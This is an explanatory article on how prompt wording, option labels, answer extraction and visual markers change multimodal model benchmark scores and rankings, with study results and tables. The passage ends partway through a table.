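# Prompt sensitivity and fair comparison in the evaluation of multimodal language models

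## What a multimodal benchmark score depends on

A multimodal language model, or multimodal model, accepts images or video as well as text and answers in text. Developers and researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and usually report the percentage each model gets right. Running a benchmark requires a prompt, which is everything the model receives for one test item: the instruction, the question, the answer options, the images, and their layout and order. Many prompts can pose the same task. Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answers or score when the prompt changes but the task does not. Because models react differently, a new prompt can also change which model scores higher.

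In a small example, *TP-Eval* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and DeepSeek-VL, on three wordings of a question about whether the person in a photograph is wearing a helmet.

| Wording | LLaVA-1.5 accuracy | DeepSeek-VL accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question: "Is the person in the picture wearing a helmet?" | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Long command: evaluate if the individual wears adequate headgear that provides safety and visibility | 0.88 | 0.61 |
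| Long question: is the individual wearing adequate headgear that provides safety and is visible? | 0.69 | 0.83 |

DeepSeek-VL leads by 14 points with the plain question, but LLaVA-1.5 leads by 27 with the long command. Rephrasing that command as a question restores DeepSeek-VL's 14-point lead.

The plain question is a slightly different task from the two longer wordings, since "adequate" and "visible" add conditions that a helmet could fail. But the long command and the long question ask for nearly the same thing, and the higher-scoring model still changes between them. The task comes from *MMT-Bench* (Ying, Meng and colleagues, 2024), which has 31,325 multiple-choice questions across 162 tasks, with at most 200 per task. Chance is a poor explanation for these differences, because an accuracy near 0.7 on 200 questions has a standard error of roughly 3 points. Selection is a more serious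 concern. Xie and colleagues tailored the long command to LLaVA-1.5, so the 27-point difference doesn't estimate the effect of an arbitrary rewording. Both models are also small, at about seven billion parameters, and date from 2023 and 2024, so current systems may well be less sensitive to wording.

### How an image and a question become an answer

Most multimodal models have three components, which Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored Flaws in Multiple-Choice VQA Evaluations*, describe in order. (VQA stands for visual question answering, the task of answering a question about an image.) A vision encoder turns the image into a series of visual tokens, each of them a list of numbers. A small network called the projector converts these into the form that the language model uses for text. Text also reaches the language model as tokens: words, pieces of words, punctuation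 marks. The system then joins the two series, so that the language model receives one sequence:

X_in = [X_text ; X_image]

The language model uses that sequence to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it, and repeats the calculation with the longer sequence until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The probability of each new token yᵢ is P(yᵢ | X_in, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁), where y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁ are the tokens of the answer so far.

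Trivial formatting can affect a model's answer because a bracket or a line break enters the sequence in the same way as the word "helmet", and every answer token depends on the whole sequence. A model may learn to ignore the bracket during training, but its design doesn't guarantee this.

Two models can receive different visual information from the same image file. LLaVA-1.5 processes a single downscaled view of the image. Gemma-3 and Phi-4 add high-resolution crops to the overall view, and Qwen-2-VL processes the whole image at high resolution.

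### From benchmark file to score

Three more benchmarks will come up repeatedly:

- *MMMU*, by Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023), has about 11,500 college-level questions in 30 subjects, from exams, quizzes and textbooks.
- *MMMU-Pro*, by Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), has 1,730 questions that remained after a filter removed those text-only models could often answer; it offers up to ten options, and a second version puts the whole question inside a screenshot or photo.
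- *MMBench*, by Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023), has 3,217 multiple-choice questions covering 20 abilities, in English and Chinese.

One MMBench item is enough to follow the whole route. The benchmark file holds an image, the question "How many apples are there in the image?", the options 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the correct answer, which is 4. The evaluator inserts the item into a prompt template, the fixed frame of wording and formatting that all items of a task share. The model might then receive the image together with this text:

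```
How many apples are there in the image?
A. 4
B. 3
C. 2
D. 1
Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly.
```

The first line is the question, the last line is the instruction, and the options are in between. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) uses this instruction as its baseline. Each option has a label (the letter) followed by a delimiter (the dot plus a space), and a separator (the line break) comes between one option and the next. The image may come before, after or within the text.

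The item itself fixes the question, the image and the content of the options. Benchmark authors choose the rest, and Rosenthal and colleagues list four choices that they consider arbitrary: the order of the options, the set of labels, the delimiter and the separator. No standard exists for any of them. Here is how the first apples option would look in the house formats of five benchmarks that they examined:

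| Benchmark | First option | Between options |
|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | (a) 4 | line break |
| HR-Bench-4K | A. 4 | line break |
| V\*Bench | A. 4 | line break |
| MMBench | A. 4 | semicolon |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | (A) 4 | line break |

Instructions vary more visibly. For MMMU-Pro, Yue and colleagues wrote two instructions. One tells the model to answer directly with the option letter, and the other tells it to think step by step and finish with a line of the form "Answer:" plus a letter. They ran every model with both and reported the higher score, so neighbouring scores in their main results can come from different instructions. MMBench uses one prompt for all models. For MMMU, Yue and colleagues used the prompt each model's developers recommended, or tuned one on a validation set if there was none.

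Some settings affect the answer without appearing in the prompt. A model can pick its next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, or always take the most likely one. Rosenthal and colleagues always took the most likely token, so that a repeated run gives the same output. They also capped the response at the number of tokens in the longest option label. This saves computation, but a model that opens with "The answer is" reaches the limit before it gives the label.

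A score also depends on answer extraction, the step that turns a free-text response into something an evaluator can mark right or wrong. Rosenthal and colleagues accept only an exact match with the label, so they mark "A." wrong because of the full stop. For MMBench, Liu and colleagues use a program that first looks for a label in the response. If it finds none, GPT-4 matches the response to one of the options, or returns the dummy label "Z" when nothing fits. A reply of "There are four apples" would therefore count as correct if the correct option were "four apples". Ying and colleagues use a similar sequence for MMT-Bench, but also check for the text of an option before they use ChatGPT.

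The choice of answer extractor can affect scores more than many real differences between models do. In single runs on MMBench's development questions, the same VisualGLM-6B responses scored 39.9% with label matching alone and 23.2 points higher when GPT-4 extracted answers from the responses that label matching left unresolved.

An answer that is easy to extract can also mislead. On an MMT-Bench task about similarities between two pictures, Xie and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to all 180 questions. A slight rewording nearly doubled its accuracy. A better extractor could not have fixed the original run, because the responses were already readable but did not depend on the pictures.

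The last step is to average. For one task, this gives accuracy, the number of correct items divided by the number of items. For an overall score, the evaluator must also decide which results to combine and how. The MMMU-Pro score is the mean of the scores on the ten-option version and the version with the question inside the image. GPT-4o got 54.0% and 49.7% on these, or about 52% overall. On MMT-Bench, GPT-4V has an overall score of 62.0, which drops to 55.6 when the evaluator leaves out the visual recognition tasks.

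### Circular evaluation

Option order is the only arbitrary choice for which benchmark builders have a widely used remedy. Liu and colleagues noticed that many models pick some letters more often than others, whatever the question. On a four-option question, a model that always answers "A" gets credit whenever the correct answer is listed first. Random guessing also yields about 25%, which narrows the differences between models.

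Their remedy, circular evaluation, puts each question to the model as many times as it has options. Each time the options move along by one place while the labels stay put. The model gets credit for the item only if it answers every version correctly. Liu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the apples question:

| Pass | Options under A, B, C, D | Correct label | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
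| 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | A | A |
| 2 | 3, 2, 1, 4 | D | D |
| 3 | 2, 1, 4, 3 | C | B |
| 4 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | B | B |

The evaluator asks each four-option item four times, reordering the options each time, and scores the item zero if any answer is wrong. A model that always says "A" therefore fails every item, and a random guesser passes an item with probability (1/4)⁴, or about 0.4%. This takes less than four times the computation of asking each item once, since the evaluator can drop an item after its first wrong answer.

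The rule lowers nearly every model's score, but by very different amounts. OpenFlamingo v2 falls from 36.7% to 2.6%, so almost all of its single-pass score came from guessing or a preference for certain letters. GPT-4V loses 10.8 points, Qwen-VL-Max 8.7 and InternLM-XComposer2 only 4.7, which is enough to change the order of the top three. With a single pass, GPT-4V and Qwen-VL-Max both score about 85%, ahead of InternLM-XComposer2 at about 84%. Under circular evaluation, InternLM-XComposer2 leads with 79.1%, followed by Qwen-VL-Max with 76.4% and GPT-4V with 74.3%. The two evaluations use the same questions and instruction, and differ only in how often each question is asked and what counts as success.

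Readers of a published score need to know which version of the procedure produced it. Rosenthal and colleagues also rotate the options, but they appear to score each rotated copy as a separate question, which turns the 1,145 questions of A-OKVQA into 4,580. The apples item would then earn three quarters of a point instead of none, and the model that always says "A" would still get 25%. This averaging cancels the effect of the correct answer's position but does not penalise inconsistency, so the two kinds of score are not comparable.

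Neither version tests every option order, since four options have 24 possible arrangements and rotation tries only four. Rotation also keeps labels, delimiters, separators and wording fixed, so a model can pass every rotation and still change its answer when "A." becomes "(a)".

### Early evidence

Concern about wording predates multimodal language models. Visual question answering systems were then usually networks trained only for that task. *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such systems could handle rephrased questions. The researchers took 40,504 questions, one per image, and had people write three rephrasings of each that kept the same answer. A second round of annotators checked the rephrasings and sent 1,320 back for rewriting. A system called MUTAN scored 59.08 on the original questions and 46.87 on the rephrasings.

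Shah and colleagues also proposed a consensus score, a precursor to circular evaluation. For a group of n versions of a question, CS(k) is the share of all subsets of size k in which the system answers every version correctly. A system that gets three out of four versions right has CS(1) = 3/4, CS(2) = 3/6, CS(3) = 1/4 and CS(4) = 0. MUTAN's average score over the dataset fell from 56.68% at k = 1 to 32.76% at k = 4. It answered more than half of the individual versions correctly, but got all four wordings right for only about a third of the questions.

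Prompt templates, in the sense used here, came into image recognition with CLIP, which scores how well an image and a text match. To classify an image, the user writes a short text for each category and sees which fits best, so the wording of those texts becomes part of the classifier. Ismithdeen and colleagues cite research on prompt variation in CLIP-based models as a forerunner of their own.

The argument about fair comparison developed in work on text-only language models. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the prompt's separators, spacing, capitalisation and numbering style. At the extreme, with a few worked examples in the prompt, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on one task differed by 76 points between equivalent formats. The median spread across tasks and models was 7.5 points over ten formats.

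A prompt format that suited one model often did not suit another. Sclar and colleagues took cases where one of two models won by at least two points, then switched to a different format. For LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, the other model then won by at least two points about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 test samples, so an evaluator who tried only one of the two formats would have had a significant result without knowing that the other format reversed it.

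## How wording and answer format change multiple-choice scores

Sclar and colleagues found their reversals in text-only models. Two 2025 studies looked for similar effects in multimodal models. Ismithdeen and colleagues mostly changed the instruction, while Rosenthal and colleagues kept it nearly constant and changed how the answer options were labelled and punctuated.

### Sixty-one prompts

Ismithdeen and colleagues wrote 61 prompts in 15 categories. Some include a request for step-by-step reasoning, a persona for the model, a threatened penalty or a promised tip. Others have misspelled instructions or put the whole item in JSON, a structured data format. They tested the prompts on eight open models, with one billion to 38 billion parameters, and on two proprietary ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which both date from 2024 and are now several generations old.

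The questions came from MMStar, MVBench and the four-option version of MMMU-Pro. MMStar has 1,500 questions that its builders selected because a model needs the image to answer them. MVBench has 4,000 questions about videos, 200 for each of 20 tasks. Two of the prompts make sense only for video, so the two image benchmarks use the other 59.

To save money, the researchers tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on only 100 of the MVBench videos, so an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 5 points. They also ran the open models on these 100 videos and judged the results consistent with the full set. The averages stayed within about 2.5 points, but InternVL2.5-38B, which scores three points higher than the 8-billion-parameter version on the full set, scored slightly lower on the 100 videos. The image benchmarks are therefore better evidence on the proprietary models.

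These are nine of the prompts, shortened, with the accuracy of four models on MMMU-Pro. LETTER is a placeholder for the option label.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | InternVL2.5-38B | InternVL2.5-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: answer with the option letter directly | 53.5 | 58.3 | 59.3 | 36.6 |
| Baseline with misspellings: "Ansr with the optin lttr" | 53.7 | 57.2 | 59.6 | 35.5 |
| Respond only with LETTER | 52.7 | 55.7 | 59.5 | 31.4 |
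| Answer in the format "Answer: LETTER" | 61.3 | 57.9 | 58.6 | 36.3 |
| The last line of the response should be "Answer: LETTER" | 66.2 | 65.8 | 57.7 | 35.5 |
| A wrong answer will bring a "strict penalty" | 59.6 | 58.4 | 57.1 | 33.0 |
| In the past, 70% of similar questions had C as the answer | 56.7 | 56.5 | 56.7 | 31.7 |
| Act as a seasoned politician | 58.0 | 54.6 | 58.4 | 19.4 |
| Act as a careless student | 39.6 | 18.3 | 54.7 | 28.2 |

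Misspelling the instruction hardly affects these models' scores, but asking for a different answer format greatly affects the scores of two models. On the same questions and options, GPT-4o scores 13.5 points higher when the prompt asks it to end with a line giving the letter than when it asks for only the letter. Ismithdeen and colleagues report that such changes in answer-format wording shift scores by up to 15%. The closest match in their score tables is Gemini 1.5 Pro on the ten-option version of MMMU-Pro. The model scored 40.1% with a prompt that ended in "Best Choice: $LETTER" and 54.6% with the last-line prompt.

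Some prompts moved scores by much more than 15 points, but for reasons that have little to do with wording. With the careless-student prompt, which describes the model as overlooking visual details and often making mistakes, Gemini 1.5 Pro drops 40 points to 18.3%, which is worse than guessing. It probably recognised many of the correct answers and avoided them to follow the prompt. Because the prompt sets a different task from the baseline, the drop isn't evidence of prompt sensitivity, which requires the task to stay the same. The same objection applies to the misleading hint about option C and to a prompt that adds three escape options such as "Not sure", which lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's MMMU-Pro score by ten points.

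The politician persona lowered InternVL2.5-1B's score for a different reason. The version of that prompt for open models ended with an instruction to respond only with "$LETTER", and the model copied the placeholder instead of filling it in. It also repeated the template with the penalty prompt, which lowered its MVBench score by 23.6 points. GPT-4o refused to answer more often when the dollar sign was present, so the researchers removed the sign from its prompts. They excluded GPT-4o's remaining refusals from its accuracy but marked unusable responses from other models wrong, which gives GPT-4o a slight advantage of unknown size.

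### The baseline prompt and the average

Because a single prompt can make a model look better than it is, Ismithdeen and colleagues also report a trimmed mean, which is the average of a model's prompt scores after discarding the highest and lowest tenth. Here are both figures for MMMU-Pro, along with the score from the last-line prompt.

| Model | Baseline | Trimmed mean | Last-line prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
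| InternVL2.5-38B | 59.3 | 57.9 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.3 | 57.0 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4o | 53.5 | 57.8 | 66.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 49.5 | 47.8 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 45.8 | 44.2 | 43.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 43.1 | 43.0 | 42.3 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 36.6 | 33.1 | 35.5 |

On the same questions, InternVL2.5-38B leads GPT-4o by almost six points with the baseline prompt but trails it by 8.5 points with the last-line prompt. The two models are level on the trimmed mean.

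Across the three benchmarks, open models usually score higher with the baseline than on the trimmed mean, and proprietary models usually score lower, though Gemini 1.5 Pro on MMMU-Pro is an exception. InternVL2.5-1B has the largest gap, scoring 50.0% on MMStar with the baseline and 43.6% on the trimmed mean. Ismithdeen and colleagues chose the baseline because it is the simplest way to pose a multiple-choice question, but it requires models to answer with only a letter, which lowers some models' scores more than others'.

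### Why the proprietary models reacted more strongly

To compare categories, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of each model's scores within each category. They considered a model highly sensitive to a category if this value was above the median of 0.78 points. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were highly sensitive to all 15 categories. Only six categories met this threshold in at least five of the eight open models: structured formats, step-by-step reasoning, ambiguity, target audience, personas and answer format.

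Ismithdeen and colleagues attribute this contrast to training. They argue that developers train proprietary models heavily to follow instructions, so small changes in an instruction visibly change the models' behaviour, while open models follow instructions less closely and therefore give steadier results. The effect of the careless-student prompt fits this explanation well. It lowered GPT-4o's score on MMStar by 25 points and LLaVA-OneVision's by about one.

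Evidence from text-only models suggests the opposite. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compares base models with versions trained to follow instructions or chat, and finds the trained versions less sensitive to the prompt. Sensitivity also falls as models within a series get larger. These results make it hard to argue that instruction training generally increases sensitivity. They don't refute the explanation, however, because the paper compares base models with trained ones rather than lightly trained models with heavily trained ones.

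A rival explanation is that "answer with the letter only" suppresses reasoning in models that gain from it, because a model that has to start with the letter has no written working to draw on. The MMMU-Pro scores allow a rough test. GPT-4o scores between 51.5% and 57.0% on the sixteen prompts that ask for the letter directly, which vary in spelling, layout and emphasis. It scores between 64.6% and 68.0% on the five prompts that either ask for reasoning or ask only that the last line contain the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro shows a similar gap, with 52.7% to 59.5% on the first group and 64.1% to 65.9% on the second.

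If room to reason explains the extra sensitivity, most of it should disappear without those five prompts. On MMStar, leaving them out together with the careless student leaves 53 prompts:

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.5 | 56.9 | 6.4 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 63.3 | 69.6 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o | 47.1 | 59.7 | 12.6 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro is now no more sensitive to prompts than a large open model. GPT-4o is still more sensitive, so the rival explanation accounts for only part of its behaviour. The results by subject also fit that explanation, although they average over all models. Scores varied most in mathematics on MMStar and in electronics and accounting on MMMU-Pro, where written working should help.

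The rival explanation does not easily account for one result in the appendix. According to the prompt list, the proprietary models also received the last-line ending in 14 other prompts, which add a persona, an audience, a reward or some expression of doubt. GPT-4o scored only 56.2% to 61.0% on these, compared with 66.2% when the ending stood alone, so permission to write more was evidently not enough to produce the higher score. The added text may have led the model to answer briefly anyway. In that case, a narrower form of the explanation could still hold, in which the score depends on whether the model actually reasons before it answers. The lengths of the responses would show whether this happened, but Ismithdeen and colleagues report only the scores.

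The comparison between open and proprietary models is also flawed, because the researchers ended many prompts differently for the two groups after noticing that they preferred different answer formats. In the step-by-step category, proprietary models could reason and then finish with the answer. Open models were told to "think step by step" but respond only with the letter, which left them no room to write the steps. The finding that step-by-step prompts don't help open models is therefore little evidence about reasoning. The last-line prompt is a fairer test because every model received it. Compared with the baseline on MMMU-Pro, it lowered InternVL2.5-38B's score by 1.6 points and InternVL2.5-8B's by 4.1. On MMStar, it raised Llama-3.2-11B-Vision's score by 1.2 points. So the open models mostly didn't gain from the extra room, though the prompt doesn't explicitly ask for reasoning and some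 of them may have skipped it.

Later work supports the premise that reasoning helps only some models on some tasks. *Learning to Group and Order* (2026) compares nearly the same two instructions on image, 3D and video benchmarks. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, more so for the smaller model. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets 83.4% on chart questions when it answers directly and 79.2% when it reasons first.

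*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) reports that short written reasoning significantly lowered the accuracy of six out of eight open models on questions about spatial relations, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. Without one difficult set of questions about depth, three models lost accuracy and one gained. As a control, the study placed neutral text of the same length in a separate turn of the conversation, and all eight models stayed within 2.3 points of their accuracy when answering directly. The content of the reasoning therefore lowered accuracy, not its length. The questions mostly test perception, so the same models might still gain from reasoning on college-level problems.

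Both explanations may matter less for newer systems. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) distinguishes general models from reasoning models, which produce much longer chains of reasoning and can correct themselves along the way. A reasoning model told to reply with one letter may still work through the problem before it answers.

### The prompting advice

Based on their results, Ismithdeen and colleagues recommend different prompts for open and proprietary models. For open models, they recommend short, direct instructions, clear headings for the question and the options, and labels in brackets, as in "(A)". They advise against JSON, Markdown, personas, rewards and threats. For proprietary models, they recommend leaving room for reasoning and not requiring the answer to be only a letter. They think structured formats do no harm with these models and that penalties or rewards can help.

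The advice to give models room to reason is well supported for the two models tested. The evidence for the other advice is weaker. GPT-4o scores 59.2% on MMMU-Pro with the JSON prompt, against 53.5% with the baseline, but the JSON prompt also replaces the bare letter with "Answer: LETTER". That change alone raises GPT-4o to 61.3%, so the JSON format itself may have had no effect or even lowered the score slightly. The evidence for bracketed labels comes largely from the InternVL models, which gain about 2.5 points on MVBench. On MMStar, changing "A." to "(A)" shifts no open model's score by more than 0.8 points.

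The averages behind the advice for open models also exclude any score below 80% of that model's baseline, which Ismithdeen and colleagues discuss separately as special cases. An evaluator who wants to avoid large drops in score, and not just gain a point, needs to look at those cases.

### Forty-eight option formats

Rosenthal and colleagues varied three things that many evaluators never think about:

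- the label set: A/B/C/D, a/b/c/d, 1/2/3/4 or I/II/III/IV
- the delimiter next to the label: a colon, a dot, a closing bracket or a pair of brackets
- the separator between options: a line break, a comma or a semicolon

Every combination gives 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 formats. The instruction stayed the same except that it listed the labels in use. It told the model to give only the label, with no bracket, colon or dot. The researchers tested seven open models, all with language models of seven billion parameters or fewer, on A-OKVQA, HRBench-4K, MMBench, MME-RealWorld-Lite and V\*Bench. They used circular evaluation throughout. The whole experiment took nearly 6.9 million answers. (The paper gives the total as 6,807,192, but its own counts per dataset add up to 6,870,192.)

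Switching between two of the 48 formats changes the model ranking on A-OKVQA, a test of general knowledge about everyday pictures. The dataset's own format uses labels such as "(a)" and line breaks, while the other uses "A." and commas. Coverage is the share of responses that contain a valid option label, measured here by exact matching.

| Model | Accuracy with "(a)" and line breaks | Coverage with "(a)" and line breaks | Accuracy with "A." and commas |
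|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 88.0 | 100 | 87.3 |
| Phi-4 | 82.6 | 100 | 82.8 |
| Phi-3.5 | 78.7 | 96.2 | 76.9 |
| Gemma-3 | 78.1 | 100 | 78.0 |
| Qwen-2-VL | 44.3 | 54.0 | 83.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.4 | 47.5 | 89.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 73.8 |

When the answer options change from "(a)" with line breaks to "A." with commas, LLaVA-OneVision rises from sixth place to first. Phi-3.5 falls from third to sixth because other models overtake it, while its own accuracy changes by less than two points. With "A." and commas, all seven models give only valid labels. With "(a)" and line breaks, more than half of LLaVA-OneVision's responses are not valid labels, but about 89% of the valid ones are correct, so the format mainly changes how this model writes its answers.

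Numeric labels were even worse. LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3.5 had 0% coverage with 1/2/3/4, whatever the delimiter or separator. Rosenthal and colleagues treat low coverage as a failure to follow instructions. But exactly zero coverage across all 12 numeric formats could also be a scoring problem rather than a vision problem, if the way these models write digits clashed with the strict matching or the cap on response length.

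Coverage doesn't explain every difference in score. With line breaks between the options, LLaVA-OneVision scores 91.1% on A-OKVQA when the labels are in the "A." style but 59.9% when they are in the "I." style, even though over 99% of its responses are still valid labels. With Roman numerals, the model favors certain positions in the list, so the answers it chooses change. Circular evaluation reveals the resulting drop in score but doesn't remove it.

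Rosenthal and colleagues measured how far each label set, delimiter or separator moved a model's score from its average on a dataset. Each deviation is an average over 12 or 16 formats, so a single format can move the score further.

| Model | Range of deviations from the model's average, in points |
|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −59 to +20 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | −48 to +28 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | −18 to +11 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | −3 to +3 |
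| Gemma-3 | −1 to +1 |

Discarding runs with coverage below 75% shrinks the largest swings. The 59-point drop disappears, and Phi-3.5 looks fairly stable. LLaVA-OneVision then has the widest range, from −21 to +8, as one would expect if Roman numerals really do change its choices. Phi-4, whose coverage was never that low, is the third most sensitive model.

Changing the format affects model rankings more on some benchmarks than on others, and a large gap between models can remain even when formatting shifts scores considerably. On A-OKVQA and MME-RealWorld-Lite, no model leads in all formats. On MMBench, Qwen-2.5-VL is always first, though several models below it change places. On HRBench-4K, the order barely changes.

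### Which formatting choices matter

Rosenthal and colleagues used a linear mixed model to separate the three choices. This is a regression that gives every pair of model and dataset its own starting level:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁(label set) + β₂(delimiter) + β₃(separator) + u + ε

Here u is the adjustment for the particular model and dataset, and ε is what remains unexplained. The β terms are the average effects of switching away from a reference format with lowercase letters, a closing bracket and commas as separators. Switching to capital letters raises the score by 6 points, while switching to numbers lowers it by 10. Using a pair of brackets instead of one lowers the score by 5 points. Changing the separator has no significant effect.

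These averages can misrepresent the effect on a typical model. Two of the seven models score zero with numeric labels, which is enough to produce a large negative average even if numbers have no effect on the other five. The regression also adds up the effects of labels and delimiters as if they were independent, but they interact. With line breaks on A-OKVQA, LLaVA-OneVision has trouble with lowercase letters and double brackets only when they occur together. It gets 90.8% with "a." and 90.7% with "(A)", but 42.4% with "(a)".

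Changing the answer format can also lower accuracy on questions a model answers confidently. The researchers sorted questions by how strongly a model favoured the correct label in the dataset's usual format. On V\*Bench, which asks about details in high-resolution images, some formats lowered LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy about equally on its most and least confident questions. For Qwen-2-VL, accuracy fell most on the most confident fifth of questions. Evaluators therefore can't identify the vulnerable questions by looking for low confidence.

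### Three attempted remedies

Researchers have proposed several corrections for models that favour certain answer labels or positions. Rosenthal and colleagues tested whether three of these corrections also protect against the effects of formatting.

PriDe estimates in advance how strongly a model favours each label, using calibration questions with rotated options. It then divides that preference out:

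corrected probability of an option ∝ observed probability of its label ÷ prior probability of that label

Position-invariant accuracy keeps the model's answers but adjusts the score, weighting the correct answers at each position by how often the model chose that position overall. Both methods need a fixed number of options, so neither works on V\*Bench.

Cloze scoring removes the list of options from the prompt, so there are no labels, delimiters or separators to vary. The prompt contains only the image and the question, and the evaluator calculates each option's perplexity, which measures how improbable the option is as a continuation. For an option with tokens y₁, …, yₙ and input X_in, the perplexity is (∏ P(yᵢ | X_in, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁))^(−1/n). The option with the lowest perplexity counts as the model's answer.

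The researchers ranked the models by their average accuracy over all 48 formats and used this ranking as the standard. The table gives the correlation of each method's ranking with the standard and, in brackets, how many of the seven models it put in the same position as the standard did.

| Method | A-OKVQA | HRBench-4K | V\*Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's usual format, no correction | 0.32 (3) | 0.63 (1) | 0.89 (1) |
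| Position-invariant accuracy | 0.32 (2) | 0.86 (2) | not applicable |
| PriDe | 0.86 (2) | 0.88 (3) | not applicable |
| Cloze scoring | 0.57 (0) | 0.93 (3) | 0.93 (3) |

Rosenthal and colleagues conclude from the numbers in brackets that no remedy works, since none places even half of the models at the correct rank. This criterion is harsh because a method that swapped neighbours throughout the ranking would get no credit, even though its order was nearly right. Measured by correlation, every remedy does at least as well as the uncorrected format on every dataset where it applies, and PriDe does much better on A-OKVQA.

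The standard also has a weakness, because it includes the formats in which some models gave no valid answers. Phi-3.5 averages 59.3% on A-OKVQA, for example, although it usually scores close to 80% when the answer labels aren't numbers. PriDe and cloze scoring use probabilities and don't depend on a neatly written label, so they could disagree with the standard partly because they avoid this weakness. However, both require access to the model's probabilities, which proprietary services may not provide. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* (2026) also shows that reading probabilities can fail for Qwen2.5-VL-7B when the prompt asks for reasoning.

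Rosenthal and colleagues recommend that developers publish results for several formats and train models on varied ones. They also want benchmark builders to ask open-ended questions where possible. These questions have no options to format, but their answers are harder to grade.

### Where the two studies meet

LLaVA-OneVision's MVBench accuracy stayed between 54.8% and 57.5% across all 61 of Ismithdeen and colleagues' prompts, but the model was among the least stable in Rosenthal and colleagues' experiment. Ismithdeen and colleagues always used capital letters as labels and had a second model interpret responses without a clear letter, while Rosenthal and colleagues varied the labels and accepted only exact matches. A model can be robust to changes in wording but not to changes in labels, so calling it "robust to prompts" means little without saying which parts of the prompt changed.

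The results on brackets also appear to conflict, probably for the same reason. Under exact matching, Qwen-2-VL loses almost eight points on A-OKVQA when "A." becomes "(A)", and its coverage falls to 92%. In Ismithdeen and colleagues' tests, the same change lowers its score by at most one point.

Across the studies, misspelled instructions and commas in place of line breaks usually have small effects. Changes have large effects when they alter what the model has to write, such as a different kind of label or an answer without any working. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds a similar split in medical questions, where rewording leaves most answers unchanged but shuffling the options changes 40% to 99% of them.

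Newer models have so far been tested less thoroughly. *MMPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on whether models notice flaws in their input, includes a check of three wordings on 300 items. No score moved by more than 2.9 points, and the ranking of the three models, which included Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B, stayed the same. In *I Came, I Saw, I Explained* (2026), two prompts for classifying memes gave results within four points of each other, and neither prompt was consistently better for any model. Both results are encouraging about wording, but neither check varied option labels, so they don't show that the larger effects have disappeared in newer models.

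The required answer format can determine which model scores higher. *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares an older and a newer model that have to report positions as coordinates. The older model leads by 39 points when the coordinates must be in pixels, but the newer model leads by 54 when they must be scaled to a fixed range.

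## How images, markers and the order of the material change scores

Benchmark builders can draw a dot on the image and ask about the marked point instead of asking for coordinates. The marker then becomes part of the prompt, and the choice of its colour, size and label is as arbitrary as the choice of punctuation after an option label.

*Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (Feng, Lian and colleagues, 2025) examines two marker-based tasks from BLINK, a benchmark of visual tasks that people solve at a glance. In the relative depth task, markers label two points, A and B, and the model has to say which is closer to the camera. In the semantic correspondence task, a marker shows a reference point in one image, and the model has to choose the marker on the matching part in another image. Feng, Lian and colleagues explain in *Visually Prompted Tasks are Fragile* that they became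 suspicious when they noticed that BLINK's own markers vary. Some are red and others white, and the label is sometimes above the circle and sometimes to its right.

### Sixteen marker styles

The two BLINK tasks together have only 224 questions. Feng and colleagues therefore built VPBench, which covers the same tasks with about ten times as many questions and has 35,088 annotated images across all marker styles. Their default marker is a small red circle with the label above it. The 16 styles they tested change the marker's colour, shape or size, or its label's text, size or position. They evaluated nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Scout and InternVL3-8B.

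Changing the marker shifted accuracy on the same questions by up to 21%. On VPBench's depth task, Llama 4 Scout scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash with red markers, but Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first among all nine models with blue ones. On the correspondence task, smaller label text lowered the accuracy of Llama 4 Scout and InternVL3-8B by more than 10%, and Llama 4 Scout fell from third place to sixth.

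No style was best or worst for every model. Changes to the label usually had the largest effects, while colour and shape mattered less on average. Changing red to blue strongly affected some models' scores, and Feng and colleagues suspect that these models have learned to look for red circles. For every model, at least one style produced a statistically significant difference from the default.

To show how someone could exploit this, the researchers looked for combinations of marker and test questions that would raise or lower InternVL3-8B on the BLINK depth task. These are the scores of five of the nine models:

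| Model | Default marker | Square marker | Larger label text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.4 | 90.6 | 85.9 |
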